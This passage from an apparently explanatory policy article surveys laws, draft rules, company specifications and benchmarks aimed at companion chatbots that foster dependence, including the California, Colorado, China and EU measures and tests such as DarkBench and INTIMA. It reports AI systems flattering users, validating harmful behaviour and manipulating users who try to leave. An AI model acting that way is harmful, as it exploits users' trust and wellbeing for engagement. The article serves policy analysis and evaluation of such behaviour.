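None of the three specifically bans offering more intimacy in return for more use or money, as Ani and Replika did. Washington's limits on romance and purchases would cover much of this for minors, and Colorado's draft would cover some unlocked features if the unpredictability problem were solved. Adults could still make a companion more affectionate by using it for weeks or paying for a subscription.

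Colorado revised its draft on 6 October, so the August wording may not appear in the final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce argued that parts of the new version still went beyond the law. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

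### California's second law

California passed another law on the subject in 2026, Senate Bill 1119, which limits how long minors can use companion chatbots. According to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, the governor signed it on 10 September and OpenAI supported it. The law also requires operators to assess risks to children, restrict advertising and use default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

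The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes those settings in the June version of the bill, which may differ from the final text. They would limit use to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. The chatbot would delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to a lasting memory.

That version also defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose *or effect* of optimising engagement. OpenAI has said that its flattering GPT-4o update was a mistake, which would be a good defence under a law that required intent. A law that also covered effects could still apply. The bill barred flattery only if it was excessive and likely to impair the user's ability to make their own decisions.

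Penalties in the June version were up to $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. At $5,000 each, violations involving 100 children would total $500,000, Nebraska's maximum for an operator.

### Free speech, vague terms and lost memory

Limiting a law to children makes it easier to defend, but doesn't settle the free-speech question. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have speech rights too. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule at that early stage that they do.

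This objection applies more strongly to Washington's list than to Nebraska's rule on points, because enforcing the list means judging what a chatbot said. Some of the list's terms are also vague. A maths tutor that congratulates a struggling student after every problem might be praising excessively or teaching well. IAPP's *A view from DC* comments that such laws try "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", which is difficult for a legislature to do.

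Rules that limit a chatbot's memory can make it less useful. Suppose a 16-year-old uses a chatbot to revise chemistry from January to May. If it deletes every conversation within 48 hours, it cannot detect in May that she has been confusing the same two reactions since February. Colorado's August draft would let her turn on memory herself, but California's June version would require a parent's consent, which may be hard to get for the teenagers whose parents help them least.

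There is also little evidence that turning memory off prevents attachment. Doing so made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the trial included only adults and lasted a month, which may be too short for memory to matter. Still, a rule to keep notes about schoolwork and delete intimate conversations would preserve more of memory's benefit than turning it off, if a company could reliably separate the two.

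### Rules in China and the European Union

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would protect adults as well. The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. Companies could not design such services to replace social contact or make users dependent. They would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and step in if someone showed signs of dependence. Emotional companionship for minors would require a guardian's consent.

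The draft also covered the withdrawal of features, which Replika and GPT-4o users had experienced. It told companies to handle withdrawals properly, for example by announcing them in advance. To detect dependence, however, a company has to monitor users' emotions, and it could use the same information to identify which users would be easiest to keep.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, including adults', in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. As in California's June text, the ban can apply whether the techniques are meant to distort behaviour or just have that effect. But because the harm has to be significant, the ban is unlikely to cover a streak that only leads a user to waste a little time.

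The proposed Digital Fairness Act could deal with those smaller harms. The European Commission held a consultation on it from July to October 2025, covering addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the act will not constrain chatbot companies soon.

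### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Two leading AI companies have published rules against encouraging unhealthy reliance, including in adults. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit from the friendship.

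The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the user tells Claude. Few of the programmers who handed all their work to the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial would have thought to mention wanting to learn.

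OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, instructs them not to flatter users or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

Such documents describe how a model should behave, but they don't govern which of several trained versions a company releases, what it charges or how its app counts streaks. They also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. The Model Spec had a rule against flattery in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

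A company's published promise can have legal force in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking it as deception. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. The agency can demand internal documents that outside testers cannot see.

### What tests measure

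The best-known test for manipulative chatbot behaviour is DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It has 660 prompts in six categories, including user retention. Other language models judge the replies, and they found manipulative behaviour in an average of 48% of cases across 14 models. In the user retention category, the rate for Meta's Llama 3 70B was 97%.

The category measures whether a model tries to build a friendship with the user, particularly in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is, so Llama's 97% is not the share of users it kept. A model could score badly and still lose its users, or score well while running in an app that uses many streaks to reward regular use. The models tested are also long out of date.

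Later tests measure related behaviour. Hugging Face researchers released INTIMA in August 2025, with 368 prompts based on what people write about their AI companions. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. HumanAgencyBench, from September 2025, includes tests of whether an assistant encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most overall but did worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values, so an overall score can hide a serious weakness.

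Research that the California committee cited in 2026 showed that AI models still commonly flattered users. In a Stanford study, AI models validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

These tests mostly use short exchanges with a model that has no history with the user. They are useful for comparing models, but they cannot show whether a product makes people dependent over a year.

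### What an outsider could verify

Outsiders can check compliance with some of these rules without a company's help. To test for random gifts, a researcher could open 20 accounts, send the same messages from each and record when rewards arrive. The reward is predictable if every account gets an outfit on its 500th message, but probably not if one gets it on the 40th and another on the 900th. Proving that the company intended to increase use would still require its internal documents.

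Goodbyes are easier to test. If a researcher says goodbye 300 times and never gets a manipulative reply, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for the kind of user they imitated. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including none of those users. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of about 150.

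An auditor would need to see the A/B test results, the instructions to staff and the goals that determined their bonuses to find out why a company chose one version of a model over another. California's June text required annual independent audits of child safety. The reports would have been confidential, but the attorney general could have shared them with researchers who agreed not to disclose them. Such an audit could show how much weight a company gives to return visits, if the auditors ask for it.

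Colorado's draft annual report would require operators to disclose their size, how they estimate ages, how often they referred people to crisis services, and incidents of sexual content involving minors. They would not have to disclose how often users come back or what happens when users try to leave.

### A duty of loyalty

A more general approach would require companies to act in their users' interests. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose barring companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Doctors and lawyers already owe a similar duty to their patients and clients.

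Such a duty would avoid the gap in Nebraska's law because it would apply whether a reward was random or predictable. It could also cover a company's choice between two versions of a model. If one version brought more people back but left them worse off, releasing it would be disloyal. The duty would also protect adults, and a company could still offer memory, levels or romance to people who benefit from them.

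Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a similar proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company that earns its money from engagement cannot easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. By contrast, a doctor's income does not usually depend on keeping patients ill. They also worried that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as changing the business model or increasing competition.

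Courts would also have to decide what a user's best interests are. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening may be avoiding other people, or may have nobody else to talk to. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce, such as a ban on releasing a feature after the company's own tests showed that it increased use and made users less satisfied. Companies might then stop measuring satisfaction, so the law would have to require them to measure it.

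### Published exit figures and easy pausing

Companies could also publish figures that show why people stay. In this invented example, people stay with two apps at the same rate but for very different reasons.

| Of 100 people who joined six months ago | First app | Second app |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 70 | 70 |
| Would stay even if they could take everything with them | 65 | 35 |
| Stay only because of what they would lose | 5 | 35 |

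A survey could produce rough figures of this kind, though people are bad at predicting what they would do. A company could get better figures by giving a random group of users a full export of their data and the right to keep everything they had earned if they came back. If many more users left in this group than in a comparison group, fear of losing things had been keeping people there. Other useful figures would be how long it takes to cancel and how many people start to delete their accounts but stop after seeing a message.

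An easy way to pause would help users directly. It would stop billing, silence notifications, and keep memories, levels and streaks until the user returned. The man in the earlier example who put up with 15 boring days to finish a streak could have taken those days off. Duolingo, a language-learning app, already lets people protect a streak when they miss a day, so the technical obstacles are small.

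When a user pauses their account, the company loses advertising revenue if the user would otherwise have kept using the product, but it may make money if the user would otherwise have quit for good. Companies might therefore be willing to offer short pauses without a law, but reluctant to make them long or easy to find. A rule could require the pause button to be next to the button for renewing the subscription, which anyone with an account could check.
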